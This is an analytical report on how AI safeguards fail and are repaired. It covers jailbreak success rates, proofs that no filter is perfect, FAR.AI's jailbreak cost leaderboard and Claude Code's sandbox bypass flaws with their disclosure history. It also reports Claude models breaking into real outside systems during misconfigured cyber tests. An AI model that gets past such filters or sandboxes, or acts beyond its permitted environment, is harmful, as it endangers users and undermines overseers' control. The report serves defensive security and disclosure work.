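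CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". An outside test is valuable here, particularly from the department that had imposed the controls. But the praise also covers the old safeguards, which the Amazon researchers had bypassed, so it seems to be a general judgement and doesn't confirm the 99% figure.

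The fix made the filter block more harmless requests. Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, which also catches harmful requests that look slightly too innocent to be blocked otherwise. Anthropic considers all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by June 30 minor because none reached the core harmful behaviours the classifiers are meant to block.

Fable 5 already launched with a much wider margin than any earlier Claude model. The new classifier flags even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

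When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This makes a mistaken block less annoying, but it also limits what the fix achieves. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers, so a blocked user may get much the same answer from Opus 4.8 unless that model's safeguards intervene. This fits Anthropic's aim, which is to withhold what only its strongest model can do.

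Anthropic later loosened its biology classifier. The company's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes a classifier that triggers on far fewer harmless biology questions than it did at launch. Researchers and students will welcome this, but any such change could also let through a jailbreak that the stricter classifier blocked.

### What a 1% pass rate means over many attempts

If an attack gets past a filter 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of at least one success. That chance reaches 50% at 69 attempts and 99% at 459. Anthropic's figure is "over 99%", so the real pass rate may be lower than 1%. At 0.1%, the chance of a success in 100 attempts is just under 10%.

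Real attempts are not independent, so the 63% figure can be too high or too low. Sending the same text 100 times to a classifier that always gives it the same verdict is no more likely to succeed than sending it once. An attacker who studies each refusal and rewrites the prompt may do much better than 63%. A 1% rate can also be an average of very different cases. The filter may block 99 kinds of request every time and let the hundredth through every time, so an attacker who finds that kind can keep using it.

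A public contest suggests that success at breaking AI safeguards can be uneven. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of safety tests run by the testing company Gray Swan, covers a November 2026 challenge in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models, and about 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. If each message had independently had that chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of at least one break, and the average participant sent more than 1,200. Yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Some of the others may have sent just a few messages, and some models were much easier to break than others. Still, the successful quarter averaged 133 breaks each, so skill or a reusable technique probably mattered more than persistence.

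Monitoring lowers an attacker's chance of success by limiting the number of attempts. If the provider closes an account after ten tries, the 63% falls to about 10%. An attacker with ten accounts is back at 63% unless the provider links the accounts. Providers do look for signs of this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that search across conversations for unsafe patterns that can't be seen in any single moment. Anthropic also analyses patterns of misuse after it happens.

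A wide safety margin makes this kind of monitoring harder. When a filter regularly blocks programmers fixing ordinary bugs, a blocked request is weak evidence of an attack, and closing accounts after ten blocks would lock out many innocent customers. The provider has to look at what the requests have in common, which takes longer.

OpenAI points out that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and it tries to place barriers along the whole chain. If an attack needed five separate answers and the attacker had 100 independent tries at each, with a 1% chance of success per try, the chance of getting all five would be about 10%. That is reassuring only if each step needs a different jailbreak, because a universal jailbreak that works on the first step will probably work on the others.

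### Proofs that no filter can be perfect

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that nobody can build a filter with a pass rate of zero. Such a filter would make these calculations unnecessary. The proof, by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the 1931 result that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

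The proof first assumes an ideal AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy forbids some of these prompts. There are infinitely many forbidden ones, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by putting harmless text in front of it. Vassilev treats the guardrails as a "checker", which accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. The argument then runs as follows:

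1. Pick a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n*".
2. Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement must be true of some of them.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one such prompt. Someone could then write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it finds that prompt, and outputs it.
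4. This search program is short. Apart from a fixed part, it only has to store the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n*, so a short program outputs a prompt that no short program can output. That is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement.

Vassilev concludes that any policy will miss some adversarial prompts. A second theorem extends the result to real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. Vassilev argues that there aren't enough resources on Earth to go through every possible prompt and list the right verdict for each, even though the length limit makes their number finite and such a list possible in principle.

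The step from the theorem to jailbreaks is the weak point. The checker can't verify a statement about how short a program could output the prompt, but that length has little to do with whether the prompt is harmful. A filter can block a prompt without verifying that statement. The search program in step 3 also goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which presupposes some way of recognising them. A filter that blocked everything would stop every harmful prompt, though nobody would want to use it. Vassilev's informal argument, that guardrails apply a finite set of rules to endlessly ambiguous language, is more persuasive in practice. The same sentence can be a history question or a request for attack instructions.

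*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from clearer conditions. It concerns "wrapper" defences, which process a prompt before the model receives it. Such a defence can't eliminate every failure if it treats similar prompts similarly and keeps the model useful for harmless ones. The usefulness condition excludes filters that block everything.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that, if a model could produce any text, a perfect output filter exists exactly when the set of forbidden outputs is "decidable", meaning that a program could always work out whether a given text belongs to it. A list of banned phrasings is decidable. If the set is not decidable, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

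The same paper has a more encouraging result for sandboxes. A monitor can enforce a list of forbidden actions without error if it tracks everything a program does while it runs and can halt any step. This supports treating enforcement failures as flaws that developers can fully repair, and filter misses as something to reduce. But the condition is hard to meet. Many of the sandbox escapes that Pillar Security found ran through trusted programs that the sandbox was not monitoring.

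None of these results gives the probability that an attack will succeed or how much effort it would take to find one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* states that such results do not make guardrails ineffective. Vassilev notes that his proof does not show attackers how to build a prompt, so each update to the guardrails can still make their work harder. He advises organisations to keep searching for new adversarial prompts and to update their policies to cover them.

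### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI, the non-profit that Adam Gleave runs, tried to measure how hard such prompts are to find. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the main models of four companies with the same attacks in July 2026. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. The blocks combine into more than 100 million prompts, from which the team drew 1,000 at random. An experienced tester put together another 500.

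The harmful requests covered five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per subject. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it met the same threshold again, they tried it on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set for any one subject.

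| Model | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance | Average cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The counts are probably too low. AI graders classified each answer as harmful or harmless. When the team compared them with human judgements on 600 answers, the graders had missed 23.6% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless ones.

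The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, puts the cost of a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24. The technical report also models an attacker who needs only one jailbreak but wants to be sure it works reliably. The same jailbreak costs that attacker $206. Both figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The ranking of the models stayed the same under all the settings the team used, so it deserves more trust than the dollar amounts.

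With expert guidance, the team found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, it found about as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3, or more. SpaceXAI had evidently improved its protection in biology, but the improvement did not carry over to the other subjects.

From the same set of attacks, FAR.AI derived a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily found version of these attacks can reliably get operational help with the five subjects. The standard calls only for defences that developers have described publicly and that several already use, so a company that falls short can't easily claim that the problem is unsolved. These defences include separate filters on inputs and outputs, monitors on the model's reasoning and internal activity, and training that stops a user's instructions from overriding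 the developer's. According to Timm and colleagues, the strongest safeguards they tested appear to come from more than a year of work on such defences.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the team left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can be especially effective against well-defended models, and tested only plain chat, without tools or long tasks. The team also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

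GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the gap. It withstood all 1,500 combinations in FAR.AI's test in the week of July 13, but on August 3 Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that a universal jailbreak had gotten it to help with cyberattacks. They don't say when the jailbreak was found, so it may predate FAR.AI's test. AISI, the British testing body, had already found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's launch on July 9, some of them within hours. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security company's summary of OpenAI's system card, adds that these worked on long tasks with tools and that OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the ones reported. FAR.AI's test used neither long tasks nor tools, so its clean result doesn't contradict these findings.

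Another measure of progress is how long it takes to break a system's safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's earlier tests, Davies reported that his team had broken every system it tried, but that for some models the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

Newer models still sometimes fail. In Gray Swan's tests, published in mid-November 2026, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% against GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. These rates are for individual attempts, so they can't be compared with FAR.AI's counts of universal jailbreaks.

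### Checks before calling a flaw fixed

The first check is a regression test. Before every release, developers rerun the attack that exposed the flaw. If a malformed document triggers a bug in a guardrail library, that one file may be enough for the test. Testing a filter takes a large collection of attacks, including reworded versions and attacks that earlier filters blocked, because retraining can reopen old gaps, as it did in Claude Code's auto mode classifier. Timm and colleagues advise developers to turn each jailbreak they discover into a reusable template, so later tests cover the method as well as the original wording.

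The person who reported the flaw should also test the repair. That person knows which variations worked and has no reason to test only the one in the report. OpenAI reproduces, mitigates and retests reported jailbreaks itself, which is necessary, but outsiders then have to trust its results. Even when an outsider does test the repair, they may not be able to confirm that it works. After AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI could not verify the final version because the one it received had a configuration problem.

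The result of a retest can also go out of date. Amazon fixed the DNS leak in Bedrock AgentCore's Sandbox mode in November 2025 and then withdrew the fix, so a researcher who had tested it in between would have wrongly believed that the leak was still fixed. For hosted services, it makes sense to repeat the test after a few weeks and again after any major update.

When a company changes a filter, it needs to count false positives before and after, using ordinary traffic as well as invented examples. If a service receives a million harmless requests a day, raising the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.5% blocks another 4,500 of them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than those of earlier models, and acknowledges that this causes friction for harmless users. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the increase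 comes from better detection and how much from caution without knowing how much of the blocked activity was harmful.

Finally, the fix has to reach every product that contains the faulty part. When a guardrail library is corrected, users stay exposed until the companies that build on it ship new releases. A hosted filter can have the same problem, but it is harder to see. Anthropic offers Fable 5 through its own website and developer platform, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. A successful test on the website is little evidence that the other routes are fixed unless Anthropic confirms that the same classifier guards them all.

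Models sold under one name can also have different safeguards. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in cybersecurity and biology, but its system card lists only Sol and Terra as having the new classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity. An improvement to those classifiers would not help a customer using Luna, the cheapest of the three.

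## Telling users that a protection did not work

Updating a safety tool protects users from the day they install the update, but unless the vendor tells them the tool had been failing, they may not know to check whether anyone exploited the flaw. Claude Code's network sandbox had two such flaws between October 2025 and April 2026. Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, reported both to Anthropic. He accepts that the company fixed them, but complains that it never told users the sandbox had not been working.

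### What CVE-2025-66479 covered

Anthropic added the sandbox in version 2.0.24, which Anthropic's *Changelog* dates to October 20, 2025. *Beyond permission prompts*, the Anthropic post that introduced it, told users that network isolation "ensures that Claude can only connect to approved servers". The post also warned that without this isolation, a hijacked agent could send out sensitive files, such as the SSH keys that programmers use to log in to other machines. The sandbox's code is in a separate library, sandbox-runtime, which Anthropic released as open source so that other developers could build it into their own agents.

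The first flaw affected users who had chosen the strictest setting. Guan reports in *Second Time, Same Sandbox* that people copied an empty list of allowed domains from the documentation to block all outgoing traffic. The library treated the empty list as no restriction, so commands in the sandbox could contact any server. This was an enforcement failure by the definition used here.

GitHub's advisory for this flaw, *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, is dated December 4, 2025. It credits another researcher, Ben Drucker, and lists one affected product, the sandbox-runtime package on npm, in every version before 0.0.16. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, republishes the CVE record, which lists the vendor as "anthropic-experimental" and the product as "sandbox-runtime". Neither description mentions Claude Code, where most of the affected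 people had probably entered the setting.

OpenCVE's entry of the same name (2025) shows a CVSS score of 1.8 out of 10. The score is for an attacker who already has high privileges and can read only a limited amount of data. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own warning about SSH keys.

Version 2.0.55 of Claude Code fixed the flaw on November 26, eight days before the advisory. By then, users with an empty list had been without network protection for 37 days.

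### When the second flaw began and ended

In the second flaw, code inside the sandbox could get the proxy, the outside program that checks the sandbox's network traffic, to approve a server that was not on the user's list. This was possible when the list contained a wildcard, an entry that approves every address under one domain. An attacker would first have needed to run code in the sandbox, for example through a prompt injection.

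The public sources give this sequence:

- **October 20, 2025:** Anthropic releases the sandbox, which already contains both flaws.
- **November 26:** Version 2.0.55 fixes the first flaw and still contains the second.
- **March 27, 2026:** Anthropic repairs the second flaw in the library's public code repository.
- **March 31:** Anthropic releases Claude Code 2.1.88, which it says contains the repair.
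- **April 1:** Anthropic releases 2.1.89 and 2.1.90. Guan counts 2.1.90 as the first safe version.
- **April 3:** Guan reports the flaw through HackerOne, and Anthropic closes the report as a duplicate of its own finding.
- **May 20:** Guan publishes his account, and the press picks it up.

Anthropic seems to have withdrawn Claude Code 2.1.88 and reissued its contents a day later as 2.1.89, which would partly explain the dispute over which version contained the fix. Anthropic's changelog skips from 2.1.87 to 2.1.89. The Hacker News (2026) reported that 2.1.88 had accidentally included a file exposing Claude Code's source code, and that the version was no longer available for download. *Claude Code 2.1.87-2.1.88* (ytrofr, 2026), a guide written by a user, lists the same new features under 2.1.88 that Anthropic's changelog now lists under 2.1.89.

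This explains the missing version, but not why Guan counts 2.1.89 as vulnerable. If that release contained everything in 2.1.88, it should have had the fix too. Anthropic may have built 2.1.89 with an older copy of the library, or Guan may not have tested it separately. An advisory with a range of affected versions would have given Anthropic a reason to check. It is sensible for anyone still running 2.1.89 to treat it as vulnerable, since 2.1.90 is safe by both accounts.

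The disagreement changes the length of the exposure by only one day. The user's settings matter far more:

| List of allowed domains | Exposed from | Fix released | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | October 20, 2025 | November 26, 2025 | 37 |
| Contains a wildcard | October 20, 2025 | March 31 or April 1, 2026 | 162 or 163 |
| Exact addresses only | Neither flaw applies | – | 0 |

These are minimums, because someone who didn't install the fix until June was exposed until June.

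Each of the roughly 130 versions published in those months had at least one of the two flaws. Guan writes of this period that "there was never a moment when the sandbox actually worked", but his own description doesn't support this for users in the last row, or for those with an empty list after November 26.

### Whether a broken sandbox is worse than none

"Shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one," Guan told the reporter Lyons (2026), in *Even Claude agrees*. He reasons that users who trust a broken sandbox take risks with the agent that they would avoid if they knew they had no sandbox. Such a user might let the agent read bug reports from strangers on a laptop that also holds the keys to the company's cloud account.

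Claude Code runs sandboxed commands without asking for approval each time, which cut approval prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Users who turned on the sandbox therefore had fewer chances to notice a strange command, and for part of the time its network limit did not work.

However, the prompts were already a weak protection, since users approved nearly all of them. Neither network flaw removed the sandbox's limits on which files a command could change. With the second flaw, the proxy still blocked ordinary connections to unapproved servers, so malicious code that wasn't written to exploit the flaw would have failed.

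Guan's claim is therefore too general, though it holds up well for the first flaw. People who block all network traffic usually have something to protect, and the setting they chose gave them no network protection. They would have been better off knowing there was no sandbox, because they could have used a container or a separate machine instead.

The comparison between a broken sandbox and no sandbox also matters less once the flaw is fixed, because the user can no longer choose between them. The user can still find out what happened while the sandbox was broken, but needs to know the dates to do so.

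### Anthropic's replies

In response to the complaint about the second flaw, Anthropic said that it had found and fixed the flaw before Guan's report arrived, and that the fix was in a public repository where "anyone can view" it. It had already refused Guan's request for a CVE ID for Claude Code over the first flaw, saying that "the root cause is in the library".

Guan doesn't dispute that Anthropic found the second flaw first. The earlier discovery justifies closing his report as a duplicate and reflects well on the company's internal testing. But a user whose keys might have leaked in January needs a warning regardless of who found the flaw. Notifying users is, if anything, easier after an internal discovery, because the company doesn't have to negotiate a publication date with anyone. But it is also easier for the company to stay silent, since outside researchers often publish their findings,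 as Guan did, while a flaw known only to the vendor's staff may never be made public.

The second reply is true but doesn't help most users. To learn about the flaw from the repository, a Claude Code user would have had to know that sandbox-runtime existed, recognize that a particular code change closed a security hole, and work out which release of Claude Code included it. An attacker who watches repositories for security fixes has the time and motive to do this. The change was public for four or five days before users could install it, and during that time it was more useful to attackers than to users.

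On CVE IDs, the point about the library is the strongest of the three, because a product that merely includes faulty shared code doesn't need its own ID. But the CVE Program's rules don't stop a vendor from publishing an advisory for the product under the library's existing ID. The library's CVE record could also have named Claude Code, since a record can list more than one affected product. Guan told Lyons that vendors can reasonably differ on whether to issue CVE IDs, but that "the advisory is a must".

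The library argument doesn't explain why the second flaw, which was in the same library, got no identifier there either. In July 2026 GitLab's listing for sandbox-runtime still showed only the December 2025 advisory. Other developers who had built the library into their agents needed to know about the second flaw as much as Claude Code's users did.

Delaying an announcement can be reasonable. Most users get updates automatically, and an announcement on the day of release would have alerted attackers to the flaw before everyone had updated. Anthropic handled the settings flaw CVE-2026-25725 well. It fixed the flaw in version 2.1.2 on January 9, 2026 without mentioning it in the release notes, then published an advisory four weeks later, so users had time to update and were still informed. With the second network flaw, seven weeks passed between the fix and Guan's account, and Anthropic made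 statements to the press only after he had published.

Anthropic also tracks the flaws that its models find in other people's software, and notes on its public dashboard that some maintainers "have shipped a fix without publishing an advisory". A silent fix can be an oversight by a small team with no security staff, but that explanation is less convincing for a company that regularly publishes advisories for the same product.

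Responsibility for such decisions has since become clearer. In 2025 GitHub, as the CNA, assigned the ID for the first flaw. The writer Callahan reports that Anthropic became a CNA on July 28, 2026, covering the software, services and open-source projects it develops, maintains or distributes. Anthropic can now assign IDs for flaws in both Claude Code and the library without going through GitHub.

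### What reached users through each channel

A user could have learned about the two flaws in six ways:

| Channel | First flaw | Second flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory | For the library only | None |
| Scanner alert | Only where a scanner could see the library | None |
| Release note | No mention of the sandbox | No mention of the flaw |
| Automatic update | Delivered the fix | Delivered the fix |
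| Direct notice | None, according to Guan | None, according to Guan |
| Press report | Guan's own account in December 2025 | From May 20, 2026 |

Advisories work when readers know which product to look up. Someone who searched for Claude Code in December 2025 would not have found the advisory for its sandbox bypass, which was listed under the name of a library Claude Code uses. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* quotes Guan's complaint that most Claude Code users "do not know" the library "exists by name".

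Snyk's *Protection Mechanism Failure Affecting @anthropic-ai/sandbox-runtime package, versions <0.0.16* (2025) gave scanners an entry for the first flaw a day after the advisory. But Claude Code bundled the library into its own program file, so a scanner would probably have detected Claude Code and missed the library. Since version 2.1.113, in April 2026, Claude Code has run as a compiled program, which is even harder for a scanner to inspect.

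A team that did get the alert had reasons to ignore it. GitLab rated the flaw 2.3, and Snyk also rated it low severity. Snyk's page listed an EPSS forecast of a 0.03% chance that attackers would exploit it in the next month. A company that fixes the most serious flaws first might not have reached it for a long time.

**Release notes** can warn the users who read them, but the notes for both fixes did not mention either flaw. The entry for 2.0.55 has four lines, about proxy settings, keyboard navigation, a question dialog and file search. The entries for 2.1.89 and 2.1.90 run to dozens of lines and include several permission fixes, but neither describes a flaw in the network sandbox.

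Anthropic does label other security repairs. It reported a "security vulnerability" in permission rules in its notes for 2.1.7 and marked three items "Security" in those for 2.1.113. A reader could therefore reasonably assume that a release without such a label contained nothing urgent. Even when the notes mention a failed limit, they omit how long the failure lasted. The notes for 2.1.92, for example, describe "restoring" a block on one type of connection in the Linux sandbox, which implies that the block had been missing, but they don't state from which version. Version 2.1.98 fixed permissions that stayed in force after an administrator had removed them, until the program restarted. Administrators who had withdrawn a permission because of an incident would have wanted to know which of their machines this affected.

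Some release notes do not say which bugs were fixed. The entire entry for Claude Code version 2.1.190 reads "Bug fixes and reliability improvements", according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.187 to v2.1.191 Major Updates* (2026).

Automatic updates helped the most, because they closed both holes for most users without any effort. They can take longer to reach organisations that pin the version they run or use the slower "stable" release channel that Anthropic introduced in January 2026. A programmer whose copy updated overnight from 2.1.87 to 2.1.90 also had no reason to think about what the holes had made possible the day before.

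**Direct notice** means an email or a message inside the program. Anthropic could have reached many users this way because people sign in to Claude Code with an account. In April 2026 it added a banner to its VS Code editor extension that appears when a settings file can't be read, "so users know their permission rules are not being applied". A similar banner could report a past failure. An email would miss some people who use Claude through another company's cloud, because Anthropic may not have their contact details. Organisations that turn off Claude Code's non-essential traffic would need an email, because that setting also stops the program from fetching release notes.

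**Press reports** reached a large audience seven weeks after the fix, but they introduced new mistakes. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national response team, relied on SecurityWeek and repeated its error of naming 2.1.88 as the fixed version, though its advice to install the latest version avoids the problem. OffSeq's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* (2026), an entry in an automated threat feed, told readers to update to 2.1.88 or later "when convenient" and said manual updates were required, although Claude Code normally updates itself.

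The most misleading account was ThreatCluster's *Critical Bypass Vulnerability in Anthropic Claude Code Sandbox Exposes User Data* (2026), which described the second flaw but gave it the CVE ID of the first. A security team that looked up that ID would have found a low-severity bug fixed the previous November, and could have stopped investigating. The mistake was easy to make because the second flaw had no identifier of its own.

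### Libraries inside other products, and filters on servers

When one company builds another's library into its product, notice of a flaw in the library has to pass through at least two organisations. The library's maintainers know which versions are faulty, but usually not who uses them. Only the company that makes the product knows which version of the library each release contained. If that company says nothing, users who read the library's advisory can't tell whether it applies to them.

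Users of copies in other programming languages can also miss an advisory. PyPI's *Sandbox Runtime (Python)* describes a Python version that "mirrors" Anthropic's library. The advisory covers only the npm package, so a scanner checking a Python project would raise no alert. The Python version may never have had the flaw, but its users would have to ask its maintainers to find out.

The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a pilot for adding the missing information: data about how a flaw in a component affects the products built on it. This can vary because a product's settings and use can determine whether it is vulnerable. In this case, Anthropic could have added to the library's record that Claude Code was affected up to version 2.0.54 when the list of allowed domains was empty. Scanners would then have had a product name and version to match. The pilot's approach would help only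 with flaws that have a record.

The provider of a hosted filter can repair it for every customer within minutes, but customers may never learn that it had failed. Suppose a faulty setting stops a provider's filter from checking replies for six days. A company whose medical chatbot relies on the filter would see normal service, and perhaps fewer refusals than usual. The company would have no reason to review the chatbot's answers from those six days unless the provider told it about the failure.

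The provider is also better placed than the maker of an installed tool to write a precise notice. It may have records of which requests passed through during the failure and who sent them, so it could give each customer a list of its affected requests. Anthropic could not have done this for the sandbox, because the traffic left from users' own machines. The customer still has to act before the records expire, and a developer who buys the model through a cloud company may get the notice late or not at all. If the notice does arrive, the developer has to decide whether to warn its own customers.

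### A test environment that was open to the internet

The people who run an AI system can be wrong about the limits they set on it. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the tests as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. Anthropic learned this afterwards and gave its account in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that September. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

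None of the usual software channels fits a case like this, because the faulty limit was in one organisation's test setup. There was no product for others to update and no version for a scanner to find. The owners of the systems that the models had entered had the greatest need to know, and only direct notice could reliably reach them. Public disclosure served a wider group, including other companies that run similar tests. It came in stages over six weeks, so anyone who read only the first announcement would have had an incomplete count.

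Testers can catch this kind of mistake by first trying a harmless connection that the limit should block, and stopping if it succeeds. Users of Claude Code's sandbox could have found the first network flaw this way, because an empty list let every connection through. The check would not have revealed the second flaw, because the proxy still refused ordinary requests to unapproved servers. Users can therefore partly verify a limit themselves, but they depend on the vendor to tell them about subtler failures.

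### What the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires

Since September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software products to tell users about some security problems. Article 14 applies when a manufacturer learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. The manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send them a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform the affected users, and where appropriate all users, and tell them about any steps they can take to limit the damage. The Act sets no fixed deadline for informing users, but if the manufacturer doesn't do so in good time, a national response team may.

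These duties also cover products that were on the EU market before the law took effect. They should apply to an installed coding agent sold in Europe, including its sandbox and command filter. The Act refers to vulnerabilities "contained in" the product, so the manufacturer still has the duty when the fault is in a library built into the product. On this point the law is stricter than the CVE rules that Anthropic relied on in its third reply.

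Even so, Article 14 would probably not have required a notice for either of the network flaws. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it, and Guan, SecurityWeek and Lyons describe what an attacker could have done but report no actual theft. Such evidence is also hard to get for a sandbox that runs on users' machines, because it would be in the users' own logs, which they have little reason to search until someone tells them about the flaw.

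A malicious release is a clearer case. In May 2026, an attacker put harmful code into an official release of Guardrails AI. If the same thing happened to a commercial product now, it would fit the Act's description of a severe incident well.

Other safety tools are only partly covered:

- **Free open-source libraries** are within the Act's main duties only if someone supplies them as part of a commercial activity. A company that builds such a library into a product it sells is responsible for that product.
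- **Hosted filters** count as part of a product if its manufacturer is responsible for them and the product can't perform one of its functions without them. A filter that a company sells purely as an online service generally falls outside the Act, though other EU rules on network security may apply to the provider.
- **Filter misses** are uncertain. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, but it was not written with jailbreaks in mind.

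From December 11, 2027, the Act will also require manufacturers to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed once an update is available. This must include a description of the vulnerability, the affected product, the impact, the severity and help with repairing the flaw. Manufacturers may delay publication in justified cases to give users time to update. The duty applies even without evidence of an attack, so fixing a flaw like the second one without ever disclosing it would be hard to reconcile with the Act. Manufacturers still won't be expressly required to include the dates of the exposure or advice on finding past misuse.

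### What a useful notice contains

A notice about a failed protection has to help people work out what could have happened to them. The second Claude Code flaw illustrates which facts they need, because most of those facts are now public.

The notice should name the product people use and explain which protection failed in terms they would recognise. An administrator can act on "The sandbox could allow connections to servers that were not on your approved list", and that wording gives an attacker very little help. An administrator would learn nothing from "improved proxy handling". If a library caused the problem, the notice should name it too, so that other companies using it can check their products.

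Users need to know when the protection was not working, in both version numbers and dates, because their logs are organised by date. Here the period runs from version 2.0.24 on October 20, 2025 to version 2.1.90 on April 1, 2026, or until the user installed that update. If the vendor is unsure whether 2.1.89 was safe, it should say so and advise users to assume it was not. A hosted filter has no version number, so the dates are essential.

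**The notice should state which configurations were affected.** The second flaw affected only people who had switched on the sandbox and had a wildcard in their list of allowed domains. Stating this spares everyone else an investigation, and if only 20 of a company's 500 programmers used such a list, the company can start with them. The notice should also describe the conditions for an attack, because a session in which the agent worked only on the company's own files was much less risky than one in which it read comments from strangers.

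The proxy's own records might be a poor guide to past misuse, since the proxy wrongly approved the connections. Records from a company firewall or another system outside the sandbox would be more reliable. The notice should include advice to look for connections to unfamiliar servers made while the agent was running, and a warning that finding none doesn't prove there was no misuse.

Prompt notice matters because logs expire. A company that keeps its network logs for 90 days could have examined the last 90 of the 163 days if it had been notified on April 1. By May 20, when Guan published, its logs would have covered only the last 41. The first flaw lasted 37 days, and the same company could still have checked all of them on December 4, when GitHub published the advisory for the library. A vendor that isn't ready to publish details can at least ask customers to preserve their logs.

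The notice should also state what the vendor knows about attacks and how it looked for them. "We have no evidence of exploitation" is reassuring if the vendor runs a hosted filter and has searched its records. It means much less if the vendor makes a sandbox that runs on other people's computers, unless the vendor explains what evidence it could have seen.

**Which credentials to replace.** Guan advises users who had a wildcard list on a machine that held credentials to "treat that window as a potential exfiltration event", which would mean replacing every key, password and token that the sandbox could reach. There may be many, because a sandboxed command in Claude Code can read most of the computer by default. They include the cloud credentials and GitHub tokens that Lyons mentions, as well as SSH keys.

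Replacing every credential takes a lot of work, and it may not be worth the disruption for users who never let the agent read outside material. A good notice would list the credentials in the order they should be replaced, starting with those that open production systems or let someone publish software, and would remind users to cancel the old ones after creating new ones. Since June 2026, Claude Code has had a setting that stops sandboxed commands from reading credential files and secret environment variables. Users who turn it on will have fewer credentials to replace the next time the network limit fails.
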